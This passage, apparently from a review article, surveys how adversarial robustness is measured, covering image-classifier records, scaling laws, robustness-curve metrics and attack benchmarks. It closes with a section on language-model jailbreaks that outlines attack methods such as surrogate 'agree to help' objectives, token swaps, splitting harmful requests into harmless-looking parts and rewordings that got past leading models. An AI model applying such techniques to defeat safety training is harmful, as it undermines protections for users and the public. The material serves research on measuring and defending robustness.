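| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the addition seemed to raise robustness by one to two points but actually lowered it slightly. The best CIFAR-10 score on the ranking that has held up is therefore 73.71%.

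Wu and colleagues trained a larger vision transformer for longer and reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024, doesn't list the result. The figure is probably close to right, though, because the network uses ordinary TRADES training, and later attacks have usually changed AutoAttack scores very little for this kind of defence.

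The highest recent figure, 76.63%, comes from a network with no adversarial training. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network from coupled oscillators, units whose states rotate and pull neighbouring states towards alignment. They first trained it to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then to classify. They tested it with AutoAttack's version for randomised models because the oscillators start from random states. Without the first stage of training, its robust accuracy was 64.98%, and an ordinary network given the same first stage had almost no robustness.

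Habibi and colleagues say that their figure of 76.63% isn't directly comparable with RobustBench scores. They compare it with a figure of 71.29% for DiffPure, the purification defence that Lee and Kim's stronger attack reduced to 46.8%. They also ran PGD with averaged gradients, Square Attack and transferred attacks to check for gradient masking. Until other groups have tested the network with attacks designed for it, though, its score is weaker evidence of robustness than the lower scores of adversarially trained networks.

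On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the highest AutoAttack score in *VanillaBench* is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. That network also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower the figure. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that networks became more robust to ℓ∞ changes when a few convolutional layers replaced the layer that cuts a picture into patches. Robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, which the networks had not trained on, rose even more.

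### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The 73.71% network came from a study of why such a small dataset was still unsolved. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of different quality. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on an image only once, so that the results would reflect the value of new data.

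They then fitted formulas for the loss on test pictures. For perfect synthetic data, the simplest is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. *E* is the loss that remains no matter how large *N* and *D* become. *B* and *E* change when the images are of lower quality.

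A formula like this shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. With good synthetic images, the best network size grows roughly as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as computation to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more computation, the network should therefore be about nine times larger and trained on about eleven times more images.

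By this standard, earlier record holders were too large and were trained on too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using as much computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, which is a lot for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

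The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect synthetic data. At 10^25 operations, thousands of times more than the best network used, the predicted loss is 0.53, compared with a minimum of 0.48. Getting close to the plateau would require about 10^30 operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

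A prediction so far beyond the data depends heavily on the form of the formula. Two versions gave similar floors, 0.48 and 0.52, but both assume that a fixed floor exists. The experiments covered only WideResNets trained with one recipe. They are good evidence that improving robustness by scaling up that recipe takes a great deal of compute, and weaker evidence that 90% is a limit for every method.

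### Pictures that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified, to find out whether the plateau reflected a flaw in the formulas or in the test. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled each image and gave their confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, people classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. Assuming they would also have classified correctly all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

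Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the network gave the same wrong label as most of the raters. For instance, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people.

The agreement between 90.46% and the plateau is less striking than it looks, for several reasons:

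- Three raters from one research team are a very small sample.
- Nobody checked the 7,371 pictures, and people would probably have got some of them wrong.
- The people's accuracy was about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions, or roughly 89%, so some of their mistakes came from small, unclear photographs and not from the attack.
- The attacks aimed to fool the network. An attack aimed at people might have fooled them more often.

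Still, the invalid pictures are a problem for the test itself, because the min-max formula treats the original label as correct for every picture within the budget. If an allowed change makes a picture of a horse look like a deer to people, "deer" is the reasonable answer, but the test counts it as a failure, so a classifier would have to keep answering "horse" to get a perfect score.

If the 727 judgments are correct, a classifier that always agreed with people could score at most 92.7%. The limit could be lower, since the other test pictures may also have invalid versions within the budget, which attacks on this network didn't produce. Scores in the high nineties would therefore be suspect.

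The problem is much smaller for current networks. Of the best network's 2,629 failures, 1,902 were on valid pictures, so nearly three quarters of its shortfall is a real weakness. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid pictures from the test, which raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But they found those pictures by attacking this network and looking only at its failures. Removing them would eliminate fewer of other networks' failures, so the reduced test would favour this network in a comparison.

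### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks, but papers on robustness seldom give an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 robust networks from RobustBench, measuring each against the best ordinary network on the same dataset and an ordinary network of the same design.

| Test | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best | Gap to the same design | Same, exact matches only |
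|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The accuracy gap is largest on CIFAR-100 and smallest for the ℓ2 budget. It is also smaller for the most robust networks. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes, the ten most robust networks average 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary network, but the gap is still 21.2 points on CIFAR-100.

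Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one overstates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary network usually has a different design and sometimes far more training data. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer but not exact. For 94 of the 184 networks with a match, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design, so *VanillaBench* uses the accuracy of a related design. Many of the robust CIFAR-10 networks also trained on millions of synthetic pictures that the ordinary ones didn't have, so the measured loss might be larger if both had equal data.

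Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on how often attacks happen. The best robust network gets 93.68% of unaltered pictures right and 73.71% of attacked ones. Suppose an ordinary network gets 99.5% and 0%. If all mistakes matter equally, the robust network makes fewer mistakes once more than about 7% of pictures are attacked. Compared with RobustBench's ordinary network, which gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right, the threshold is about 1.5%.

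### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

As *VanillaBench* recounts, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss of standard accuracy is inherent and doesn't come from poor training. To illustrate, suppose that in an artificial dataset like Tramèr and Boneh's, the strong feature matches the plus-or-minus label 95% of the time, and the weak features together reveal it almost perfectly. An ℓ∞ attacker can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

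An attacked plus input whose strong feature also points to plus looks just like an unaltered minus input whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It therefore predicts minus at least four times in five for inputs that look like this, even when they are attacked plus inputs. Its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, so raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% here lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

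Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), who developed TRADES, approached the trade-off by splitting the robust error in two, as *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered pictures the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across a decision boundary. TRADES training lowers both together, with a weight that sets how much the boundary error counts.

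Between the 2017 network and the best network of 2024, both errors fell by about half, the first from 12.9% to 6.3% and the second from 43.1% to 20.0%. This is consistent with the theory, which limits the best possible combinations of clean and robust accuracy, because networks far from that limit can still improve on both. Raising the TRADES weight can also lower both accuracies instead of trading one for the other. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 3 to 6 on a vision transformer, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%.

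Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes partly from how researchers define robustness. Their WideResNet-70-16, trained with a million synthetic images, has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy on RobustBench. An earlier network with the same design and amount of synthetic data has 88.54% and 64.20%, so the new definition shifted the balance slightly but didn't remove the trade-off.

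Mixing the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one has a similar effect. One such system, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Compared with the best single WideResNet-70-16 on the ranking, its clean accuracy is 1.9 points higher and its robust accuracy 1.0 point lower, a tradeoff many users would accept.

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) aims to remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by adding dummy classes. It relies on AutoAttack scores, but Yu and colleagues' dummy-aware attack later broke this kind of network far more often than AutoAttack did, so the scores aren't good evidence that the trade-off has gone.

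### AI systems that design training methods

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that further progress depends more on better algorithms than on scale. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can find such algorithms. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets language-model agents 140 research tasks, one of which is to improve on PGD adversarial training. The agent may rewrite the training attack and the training loss, but not the networks, the data or the test attacks. It sees working code for PGD training, TRADES and three other methods, and its method has to work on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

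On each measure, the scoring gives 0 to the worst existing method and 50 to the best. Lyu and colleagues report averages for a group of eight tasks that also covers attacks, privacy and unlearning. The strongest existing methods averaged 45.6 rather than 50 because no single method is best on every measure. The best agent, GPT-5.4, averaged 31.8 on its first attempt and 39.4 after up to three tests.

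For adversarial training, GPT-5.4 made the attack maximise the cross-entropy plus a term for the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong one, close to what Robey and colleagues had recommended. Qwen 3.6 Plus combined TRADES with extra weight on images the network misclassified under attack. Its method did best of the five agents' methods on both CIFAR datasets and worst on MNIST. These models date from early 2026 and had very few tests each, so the scores are weak evidence of what the stronger models released since then could do.

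## Scoring the whole range of attack sizes, 2019 to 2026

The rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10 was measured at a single budget, 8/255. Papers that use this budget rarely justify it, and a network that is more robust than another at 8/255 may be less robust at 4/255 or 12/255. Since 2019, several groups have tried to score models over the whole range of attack sizes instead.

### The case for whole curves

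In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer called the budget and the norm "somewhat arbitrary choices". Plotting the full robustness curve removes the need to choose a budget, so they asked how much the choice of norm matters.

For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve. The distance from a picture to the decision boundary is |*w*·*x* + *b*| divided by a measure of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ changes, their straight-line length for ℓ2 and their largest absolute value for ℓ1. This divisor is the same for every picture, so changing the norm multiplies every picture's distance by the same factor. The earlier linear example had weights (2, −1, 1) and a margin of 1.1, which gives distances of 0.275 in ℓ∞, 0.45 in ℓ2 and 0.55 in ℓ1.

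When the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer placed a set of points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. Robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks stays at 100% up to that budget and then drops to zero. Under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks, the same classifier loses accuracy in several steps. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so a network's ℓ∞ curve does not determine its ℓ1 curve.

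Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert took up the first choice in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. They used ℓ∞ changes to attack five small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The table gives their robust accuracy.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
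| Wide margins in one norm, with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust networks, the adversarially trained one ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Testing a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem, because Risse and his co-authors proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

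A full curve can also reveal overfitting to a budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of two networks bent near the training budget of 0.1. Training may have moved the decision boundary only just past that distance.

Readers of a curve still have to judge which attack sizes matter. To help, Risse and colleagues measured how far apart pictures of different classes are. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the closest two from different classes differ by 0.27 in ℓ∞. For German traffic signs, the smallest difference is 0.07. An attacker who can change each picture in such a pair by half the difference between them can make the two identical, so any classifier will mislabel at least one. Some errors are therefore unavoidable from about 34/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 on the traffic signs.

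### Adversarial hypervolume

Robust accuracy does not measure how close a model came to making a mistake. The adversarial hypervolume of Guo and colleagues includes this by scoring the model's confidence at each attack size.

They define the confidence margin as the probability the model gives the true label minus the highest probability it gives any other label, and set it to zero if the answer is wrong. For each picture, an attack looks for the change of each size that makes the margin as small as possible. The lowest margins F(*z*), plotted against the size *z*, form the picture's adversarial frontier. The hypervolume is the area of the rectangles that fit beneath it:

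$$\mathrm{HV} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - z_{i-1})\,F(z_i), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

If the margin is 0.6 at size 2 and 0.3 at size 4, the rectangles have a total area of 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8. Guo and colleagues use ten equal intervals up to 8/255 for ℓ∞ or 0.5 for ℓ2, and rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, which would give the example a score of 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. Each rectangle's height is the margin at the right-hand end of its interval, so the total is slightly below the area under the curve. In their tests, this error became negligible with more than ten intervals.

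The average hypervolume over all pictures is the mean robust accuracy at the ten attack sizes, weighted by confidence. If every positive margin counted as 1, it would equal the unweighted mean.

The table compares five CIFAR-10 networks. The first was trained with budgets that grew over time, a method Guo and colleagues designed to raise the hypervolume.

| Network and training | ℓ2 accuracy at 0.5 | ℓ2 hypervolume | ℓ∞ accuracy at 8/255 | ℓ∞ hypervolume |
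|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, growing budgets | 76.3% | 0.725 | 54.7% | 0.462 |
| ResNet-18, helper-based training | 76.3% | 0.589 | 57.7% | 0.364 |
| ResNet-18, generated pictures | 74.9% | 0.638 | 57.1% | 0.429 |
| WideResNet-28-10, better diffusion models | 83.8% | 0.614 | 72.4% | 0.429 |
| WideResNet-34-10, generated pictures | 77.7% | 0.671 | 61.8% | 0.499 |

The first two networks have the same ℓ2 accuracy, but the first has a much higher hypervolume, and the difference persisted across ten random seeds. Guo and colleagues suggest using hypervolume to choose between models with similar robust accuracy.

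But a higher hypervolume doesn't necessarily mean a model is harder to fool. Suppose a model gives 50% to the true label and 30% to the nearest wrong one, so its margin is 0.2. Multiplying all its class scores by 100, the reverse of the step that broke defensive distillation, changes no predicted label but raises the margin to almost 1. Doing this to the WideResNet-28-10 would raise its ℓ∞ hypervolume to its mean robust accuracy over the ten sizes without making the network any more robust. That mean is at least 0.72, far above every ℓ∞ hypervolume in the table.

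Guo and colleagues saw this problem in their own experiments, where removing the synthetic images from training lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 54.7% to 40.8% but raised the hypervolume from 0.462 to 0.563. They attributed the mismatch to overconfidence and concluded that both measures are needed.

The metric also requires a strong attack at every size. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues reported 27.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but Kaufmann and colleagues had measured 0.0% for the same kind of network. The 20-step attack probably missed many failures, which would make the ImageNet hypervolumes too high.

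### How much of the allowed region is harmful

Robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure even if only one allowed change in a trillion fools the model. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every picture. The model's robust accuracy would still be 0%, the same as with no defence. Two metrics are meant to measure how many harmful changes there are.

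Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw changes at random from the allowed set, for example with equal probability. A model is probabilistically robust on a picture if

$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y\big] \le \rho,$$

where *f*(*x* + δ) is the predicted label and ρ is a chosen tolerance. If 8 in 1,000 possible changes cause an error, the picture passes at a tolerance of 1% and fails at 0.5%. For training, Robey and colleagues replace the highest loss in the min-max formula with the level that the loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of the changes. On CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 1%, their method beat all the others they tried by six percentage points.

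This quantity is much easier to measure than robust accuracy because it doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. If 300 random changes cause no error, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes would. But attackers don't choose changes at random, and Olivier and Raj cite evidence from Robey and colleagues that probabilistic and adversarial robustness are largely uncorrelated.

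Olivier and Raj's own metric, adversarial sparsity, still uses an attacker but restricts its search. For ℓ∞, they first move every value in the picture up or down at random by the full budget. They then let PGD choose the direction for only *m* of the values, also picked at random, and use binary search to find the smallest *m* that fools the model. Sparsity is the average of this *m* over 100 random starting patterns, and a high sparsity means that harmful changes are rare. For ℓ2, they instead pick a random direction and measure how far the attacker has to turn away from it to fool the model.

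With *m* free values, PGD can choose among 2^*m* patterns. If harmful patterns were scattered at random, a sparsity of *m* would mean that very roughly one pattern in 2^*m* is harmful. Olivier and Raj give these results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0% | 57 |
| The same with JPEG compression of inputs | 0% | 81 |
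| ResNet-18, trained on patchworks of several pictures | 0% | 105 |
| ResNet-18, PGD adversarial training | 47.2% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with augmented data | 65.8% | 202 |

A sparsity of 57 would correspond to about one harmful pattern in 10^17. This is only a rough guide because real harmful changes cluster together, but it shows how an ordinary network can pass a random test on a picture that PGD breaks easily. Removing 99% of harmful changes would raise the sparsity by only log₂ 100, or about 7.

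Sparsity can distinguish defences that all have 0% robust accuracy. JPEG compression raised sparsity for ℓ∞ attacks but not for ℓ2 attacks, where the average angle fell from 0.180 to 0.161. Olivier and Raj infer that the defence removes some harmful ℓ∞ changes and doesn't just hide gradients. Their inference is more plausible because they used a differentiable version of JPEG in the attack, but a PGD search that fails for any other reason also raises sparsity.

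The metric ranks robust networks poorly, as the last two rows of the table show, because it averages only over pictures on which the attack succeeds. Suppose those pictures have sparsities of 100, 200 and 300, for an average of 200. If better training makes the model fully robust on the third picture, that picture is no longer counted and the average falls to 150. Olivier and Raj recommend keeping accuracy as the main measure for strong defences.

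### AttackBench's score for attacks

Any measured robustness curve depends on the attack used to measure it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one forward pass through the network, which computes the class scores, or one backward pass, which computes a gradient.

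For each picture, they take the smallest successful change that any attack found. These distances give the lowest curve that the whole pool of attacks can produce, and an attack scores well if its own curve is close to this one. Let ρ₀ be the clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero, *A* the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and *A*\* the area under the lowest curve. The attack's optimality on that network is

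$$\frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}.$$

With a clean accuracy of 90% and ε₀ = 10, an attack that never succeeds leaves an area of 9 and scores 0. If the best area in the pool is 3, an attack with an area of 4.2 scores (9 − 4.2)/(9 − 3) = 0.8. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that areas aren't comparable between networks with different clean accuracies, so an average over networks needs this kind of scaling.

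On CIFAR-10, the best average scores were 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks finds smaller changes than any single attack.

The code mattered as much as the algorithm. The original version of Auto-PGD for ℓ1 scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but a version in a popular library scored about 26%. The library version started each search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. Measuring a model with it under the same query limit would give a robustness curve that was far too high.

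### Adversarial Frontiers

Scionis and colleagues used this score to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks. If attack *a* finds a distance *d*ₐ(*x*, *f*) for picture *x* on model *f*, the attack frontier is the curve that comes from the smallest distances in the pool:

$$d^{*}(x,f) = \min_{a} d_a(x,f).$$

Running every attack at full length takes too much computation, so they look for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks. They start with no attacks. At each step, they compare ways of giving each attack more queries and choose the increase that raises average optimality most per extra query. They record the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture, so a tester can start with the shortest test and extend it later.

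Scionis and colleagues built the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison is a little unfair to AutoAttack, which works at fixed budgets, because its curve had to be reconstructed by drawing lines between its results at ten budgets. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 networks and was 0.2 points weaker on average. It did much better in ℓ2, where it lowered one ImageNet network's robust accuracy at a budget of 3.0 from 20.3% to 15.5%.

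Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence without further testing if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. Extra queries can only lower the new defence's curve, although a stronger attack on the established defence might still reverse the result.

To rank defences, they reverse the idea of the attack frontier. For each picture, the defence frontier takes the largest distance among all the models, where *d*(*x*, *f*) is now the smallest change that the combination of attacks found:

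$$d_{\mathrm{def}}(x) = \max_{f} d(x,f).$$

It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each picture as the best real model for that picture. The Defense Optimality Index is the area under a model's robustness curve divided by the area under the defence frontier's curve:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} R_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} R_{\mathrm{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

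Here *R* is robust accuracy and ε_def is the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. Suppose the distances for three pictures are 4, 10 and 6 for one model and 8, 6 and 4 for another. The defence frontier is 8, 10 and 6, with a mean of 8. The models' means are 6.67 and 6, so their indices are 83% and 75%.

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They first ranked the networks by AutoAttack at a range of attack sizes. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the attack size varied. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two.

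Some of these moves reflect small differences in accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, six of the networks score between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a change of three points can move a network five places. The results are good evidence that a network's rank means little, but they don't show that most pairs of networks swap places by a wide margin.

The differences between norms are much larger. The table gives the index for seven of the CIFAR-10 networks, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced its training method.

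| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, 2021 | ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| Cui, 2024 | ℓ∞ | 37.4 | 27.6 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
| Wang, 2023 | ℓ∞ | 36.3 | 28.0 | 59.5 | 83.7 |
| Rade, 2021 | ℓ2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Jiang, 2023 | ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| Maini, 2020 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |
| Zhong, 2024 | ℓ0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |

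The Gowal network ranks first of 20 in ℓ∞ but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. The Jiang network, which was trained only against ℓ1 changes, has a higher average over the four norms than the Maini network, which was trained against three kinds of change.

### Whether the index avoids choosing a budget

As Scionis and colleagues say, the index gives a ranking without anyone having to choose a budget, but its formula still determines how much each budget counts.

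The integral runs until the defence frontier reaches zero. No model's curve is ever above the frontier, so every model's curve has also reached zero by then. The area under a complete curve is the average size of the smallest change that fools the model, and the index divides every model's area by the same number. Within one norm, the index therefore ranks models by this average, which Szegedy and colleagues reported for their networks in 2013. The new method measures it with much stronger attacks.

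This average gives equal weight to every budget, including very large ones. At 8/255, AutoAttack leaves the Gowal network with 66.5% accuracy and the Cui and Wang networks with 67.8%. But the Gowal network's average smallest change is about 5% larger than theirs, so its accuracy must be higher at some other budgets, probably larger ones. Someone who expects attacks of up to 8/255 has little reason to prefer it.

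If the area stops at a chosen attack size, the score again depends on the choice of budget. In the first section's example, model A leads by 8.0 to 7.8 if the area stops at 10/255, but model B leads by 11 to 8 if it continues to the end. The hypervolume stops at 8/255, the usual budget, so it ignores larger attacks. An area that continues to the end rewards a model for keeping its answer under changes so large that the original label may no longer be right.

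Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area under the curve doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large changes, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. Publishing the smallest change that fools the model on each picture would make this easier, because anyone could then compute robust accuracy at any budget or a differently weighted average.

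The index also depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a very robust model raises the defence frontier and lowers every other model's score, though it doesn't change their order within a norm. A model's score can also rise when the attack gets stronger. In ℓ0, the Jiang network's score rose from 59.8 with 4,000 queries to 63.4 with 12,000. The extra queries can only have lowered its own curve, so the frontier must have fallen faster. Scionis and colleagues released a fixed pool of models so that later scores would have the same reference.

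Other scores that depend on a pool can also change the order. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) scores each noise curve by the share of the range over which it is better than another curve, averaged over all the other curves. Suppose curve A is better than curve B over 60% of the range, so A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. If a third curve is better than A everywhere and better than B over 65% of the range, adding it lowers A's score to 0.3 and B's to 0.375. B is then ahead of A, although neither curve has changed.

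All the attacks in the pool are white-box and use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool can't reliably test defences that hide their gradients. Such a defence could appear robust at every budget, and averaging over the budgets would not correct the error.

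## Language models and the attack success rate, 2023 to 2026

To measure the robustness of an image classifier, researchers need an agreed set of allowed changes, an exact test for a wrong answer and a search that can follow gradients. They have none of these for large language models. Most of the attacks in this section are jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a model produce harmful content that its developer trained it to refuse.

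### No budget, no loss, no small steps

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argued that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and measure. An image attacker has to stay close to the original picture because the right answer depends on the picture. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. But some replies from a language model are harmful whatever the user typed, so there is no original to stay close to, and researchers usually let the attacker write anything. They still have to exclude cases where the attacker supplies harmful text and the model repeats it, because these reveal no new weakness. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial.

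There is no formula for deciding whether a model's reply is harmful. Researchers first searched replies for refusal phrases and later used another language model as the judge, which Rando and colleagues consider circular. Human judges who aren't experts often can't tell whether technical instructions would work.

An attacker who wants a gradient therefore has to use a substitute goal, such as raising the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. This gradient is hard to use because text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient shows the effect of changing those numbers slightly, but the attacker can only swap one whole token for another, which changes the numbers by a large amount.

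PGD can search the roughly 10^3780 permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 picture because it can take small steps. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives far fewer possibilities, about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens, so their number isn't the main obstacle to attacking a language model.

White-box attacks on undefended image classifiers almost always succeed. As of early 2025, according to Schwinn and colleagues, automated attacks on undefended language models typically succeeded on far fewer than 100% of requests, and human attackers still did better. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust. Adaptive re-testing has overturned reported defences for language models, as it has for image classifiers.

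Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. One is that norm budgets were always a simplification, so the field has moved on to the real problem. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model never needs to give certain answers. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

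### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues proposed narrowing the problem until it can be measured exactly. Researchers could test only whether an attack gets a model to use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. They could also score an attack by how much it raises the probability of a fixed piece of text, which requires no judge.

They also suggested training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a successful input exists, so if the attack finds nothing, the search has failed. This resembles planting adversarial examples in an image classifier to check an attack. They asked for shared leaderboards and for more work on models with published weights, since developers can change a commercial model without notice.

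Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on narrow tasks may not carry over to real threats. People found that simple rewordings of harmful requests got past most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A fixed target is also a surrogate, like the cross-entropy loss for images, because a reply can begin by agreeing to help and then contain nothing harmful.

The two groups partly agree. Rando and colleagues also recommend formal, well-defined problems for research that aims at scientific understanding, and accept vaguer ones for demonstrating real vulnerabilities. Exact targets are better for comparing search algorithms, but they can't show how safe a deployed chatbot is.

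### Min-max training of language models

Adversarial training is still possible for language models, because it needs only an attack that a program can run during training. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on attacked prompts. Their gradient-guided attack took 20 minutes per prompt, far too long to restart for every batch as PGD training does. Instead, they kept a pool of 180 attacked prompts and, for each batch, ran five more steps of the attack on eight of them against the current model.

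Attacks of this type succeeded 5.9% of the time against the adversarially trained model and 30.2% of the time against the next most robust model in the comparison. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training.

A cheaper method skips the text and changes the embeddings directly, within a budget. Let *x* be a harmful request, *y* a safe reply, ŷ a harmful one, and δ the change that the attack finds to make ŷ more likely. The trainer then lowers the average of

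$$L = \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta),$$

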